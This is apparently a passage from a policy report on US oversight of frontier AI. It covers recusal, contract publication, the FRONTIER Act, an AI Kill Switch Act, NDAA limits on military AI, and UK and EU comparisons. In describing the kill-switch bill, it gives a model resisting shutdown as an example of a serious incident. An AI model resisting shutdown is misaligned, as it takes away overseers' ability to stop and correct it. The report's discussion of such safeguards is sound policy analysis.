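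The wall would divide the agency only below the director, who makes the determination under the June order and also commands US Cyber Command. Walls inside the NSA have also not lasted well. In December 2013, after the Snowden leaks, President Obama's review group recommended moving the NSA's defensive directorate into a separate agency. Obama didn't separate it, and in 2016 the NSA merged its defensive and offensive directorates. It set up a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019.

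Access logs would be the best evidence of a breach, if someone outside the agency could read them. Outsiders might also notice the Pentagon's contract negotiators quoting test results they shouldn't have seen, or American hackers using a flaw that only the testers' model had found.

Recusal would bar an agency from decisions about a developer while the two are in a serious dispute. If the rule had existed in 2026, the Pentagon couldn't have rated Anthropic's models while fighting the company in court. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so the NSA director would have had to step aside too, and the June order names no substitute.

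The rule would need a narrow trigger. If ordinary contract talks counted as a dispute, the Pentagon would have to recuse itself from decisions about nearly every major developer, since it buys or wants to buy from them. If any lawsuit counted, a developer could sue just to remove a strict agency from the decision. A sensible trigger might be a formal sanction by the agency against the developer, or a lawsuit over such a sanction. The NSA's testers could keep working, because the rule would cover only the decision.

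Recusal has failed if the substitute adopts the recused official's draft, or if the official's name keeps appearing in meeting records. Recusal doesn't affect how the agency uses models it already has.

### Publishing contracts and reasons

Publishing contract terms can lead to quick changes. OpenAI tightened its surveillance clause within days of publishing part of its Pentagon contract. Outsiders mainly need to see the limits on use, the name of whoever interprets those limits, and any waivers. An agency doesn't need to publish prices or technical details.

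Publication fails when an agency releases only the reassuring parts. A reader can test the published text against a concrete case, such as searching phone location data the agency has bought, to see if it makes clear whether the agency may do it. OpenAI's contract fails this test. The drawbacks of publication are that foreign governments can also read the limits, and that some developers may prefer vaguer terms if customers can see them.

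For release decisions, officials can keep an attack secret while developers fix it, then explain their decision afterward. The FRONTIER Act takes roughly this approach. It would require Commerce to publish final orders, renewals, and its reasons for lifting an order, and to justify any redactions. But Commerce wouldn't have to publish a provisional order, which can last 45 days. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. If they had been imposed through a provisional order, the public would have seen only Commerce's reasons for lifting it, or possibly nothing if the order had expired.

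Publication also matters for early access. The Center for American Progress points out that, under the secret framework, officials could give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, so that a hospital or utility could at least tell whether it qualified.

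### Courts, auditors and Congress

Courts are most useful when the government restricts a company, because the company knows about the restriction, can afford to sue and has a clear injury. LawAI, a research group on AI law, called the lack of due process in the June export controls a serious problem that Congress should fix as soon as possible. Courts help far less with surveillance, because the people affected usually don't know about it.

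Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could ask Commerce for a hearing on a provisional order, and Commerce would have to show its evidence and justify the order. But no court could review the order until Commerce made it final, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge looked at it. If the order cost Anthropic a tenth (the invented share used earlier) of its daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026, the company would lose about $830 million over those 45 days.

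Anthropic has drafted a bill that would involve a judge from the start. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it. This would protect better against a biased official, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But Anthropic has an obvious interest in making its models hard to ban. In early November the bill was still a private draft.

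Representative Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, and Congress has not passed it. The bill covers accidents, not model releases. After a serious incident, such as a model resisting shutdown or unintentionally causing ten deaths, the Department of Homeland Security could order the developer to restrict the model or shut it down. CISA's director would exercise this power after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The developer could challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. Congress would get a report, but the bill doesn't require the department to publish the order.

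Unlike the FRONTIER Act, Lieu's bill has no exception for lawful federal activity, so it might cover a military system that went wrong. It would also require developers to be able to shut their models down. That is hard to reconcile with Trump's June memorandum, which says no company should be able to disable a system that agencies depend on unless the agencies approve. It is unclear how the bill would apply to a copy of a model on a classified network that the developer can't access.

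Judges can also fail by deferring too much. The D.C. Circuit let Hegseth judge whether a milder measure would have worked against Anthropic. If courts nearly always accept a secret declaration from the agency, judicial review has become a formality. Auditors such as GAO can check matters that nobody sues over, but they can't order an agency to stop. Late answers and missing records would show that an agency isn't taking the auditors seriously.

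The Center for American Progress suggests giving Congress a way to override a restriction, but an override would be hard to win. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can cancel an executive action only by passing a measure the president can veto. Defeating a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 House members and 67 senators if everyone votes. By Lau and colleagues' count, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January, so they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Making restrictions expire unless Congress renews them would be a stronger check, but a necessary restriction could then lapse during a deadlock.

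A party needs only a majority to open investigations. Democrats have said they will look into federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) predicts intense scrutiny of Pentagon contracts. The Center for American Progress wants hearings on the Fable and GPT-5.6 decisions, which could produce documents that help settle why officials made them.

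### Limits on use written into statute

A statute is the most direct remedy for an agency's own use of AI, because it stops the agency from setting its own limits. It also makes "any lawful use" contracts less worrying, since it changes what is lawful.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defense bill is the most specific proposal close to passage. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write Directive 3000.09's review process into law, so the Pentagon couldn't drop it on its own. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to keep records of how it selected targets and what data it used. An investigator could use those records to find out whether a person had considered a strike or approved it without thought.

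The bill bans using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It doesn't ban using AI to choose nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. It is also less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic senators' proposals, so it probably wouldn't stop an agency from profiling a whole city with bought data.

The Senate bill supports military AI. It urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and would have the department set up a shared system for deploying AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, sees both chambers' bills as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy while mostly supporting innovation.

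The House passed its own version on July 22, 219 to 206. It includes a program to track AI incidents and flaws across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on their chamber's bill over military action against Iran and the level of spending. Senator Tim Kaine said in November that Congress would probably settle the bill together with defense spending, Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports. Congress still had no final text in early December. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress in October to include strong safeguards, but negotiators could still drop the Senate's limits.

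Even a good statute can fail through its definitions and waivers. The Senate bill's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", taken from the directive, still leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. The bill would also rely on the Pentagon's weapons-testing office to check that systems work, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. Outsiders should watch for a rising number of waivers, secret legal opinions about key terms, and an incident database that stays nearly empty while use grows. The main drawback of a statute is that Congress may take years to fix a limit that turns out to be foolish.

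### Britain and the European Union

Britain separates testing from buying more clearly than the United States does. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, while the Ministry of Defence and the intelligence agencies buy AI for their own missions. The institute tests models by agreement with developers and can't block a release.

The separation is incomplete. The institute works with the defense ministry's research laboratory and with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. Knowledge of an unreleased model could reach a buyer through these partnerships, much as it could through CAISI. The institute also has no power over how the armed forces or intelligence agencies use a model.

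Other British law covers some of that use. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the intelligence agencies generally need a warrant approved by a judicial commissioner to keep and examine large datasets about people who are mostly of no interest to them. The requirement is looser for data that people have little reason to consider private, and it doesn't cover the armed forces. Still, it comes closer to limiting bulk profiling than anything in the American rules on bought data.

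The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and have a model restricted or withdrawn. The Commission has no army or spy agency, so a model's public release doesn't deprive it of a weapon. It has other interests, though, such as helping European companies compete.

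The Act places almost no limits on the buyers themselves. Article 2 excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. A model on general sale remains covered even if an army also buys it. But if an intelligence service builds a system from that model for its own work, the Act doesn't cover that system, and neither does the Act's ban on inferring people's politics or religion from biometric data. National law has to regulate such systems, because the EU's treaties leave national security to member states.

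Both arrangements suggest that a government can keep testing or release decisions away from its intelligence agencies, but neither shows how to make a military accept limits on itself. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) contrasts military AI, whose limits come mostly from contract negotiations, with nuclear technology and aviation, which have binding treaties.

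### One model, two remedies

Suppose a developer has finished a model that finds software flaws better than anything on sale. The model is also very good at combining phone locations, public posts and property records into profiles of named people. While the government reviews the model for release, a military intelligence agency is negotiating to buy it and wants the developer to drop its ban on profiling Americans.

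Suppose one agency decides both questions, using the invented numbers from the first worked example. It blocks the release because it subtracts its own loss of 8 from the public's net benefit (20 − 15 − 8 = −3). It approves the profiling because it counts only half the harm to other people (10 − 7.5 = +2.5). It can also hint that the release would go better if the developer dropped its ban.

If the agency runs the tests but Commerce decides on the release, Commerce doesn't count the agency's loss of 8, so it gets 20 − 15 = +5 and allows the release. The agency can still influence the result through its test report. If the agency reported the harm as 21, Commerce would get −1 and refuse. A second team that repeated the tests and put the harm at 15 would expose the difference. The developer is under less pressure to drop its ban, but some remains because the negotiators' colleagues still write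 the report. If the agency's objections disappeared the week the developer signed the contract, Congress should ask why. If the developer gives in, the profiling goes ahead as before, because Commerce has no say over it.

Suppose instead that the agency keeps the release decision, but Congress bans military and intelligence agencies from compiling profiles of US residents without a court order for each person, wherever the data comes from. The agency can no longer buy the model for mass profiling, even under a contract that allows any lawful use. The developer can drop its own ban with little consequence. But the agency still blocks the release at −3, because the statute doesn't affect the value of keeping a hacking tool scarce.

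The agency's lawyers might try to get around the statute by interpreting "profile" to mean a stored file. Staff could then ask the model about one resident at a time and save nothing. An auditor with access to the logs would notice if the agency had asked 40,000 questions about named residents but obtained only 12 court orders. Without the logs, the agency could evade the ban for years before anyone found out.

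This model needs both remedies, but testers may use the model to find hundreds of software flaws during the review, and neither remedy determines whether the NSA must report them or may keep some for its own hackers. The terms of access could require testers to report every flaw to the software's maker. That would deprive the NSA of something it wants, so its response to the proposal would be good evidence of why it wants the 30 days.
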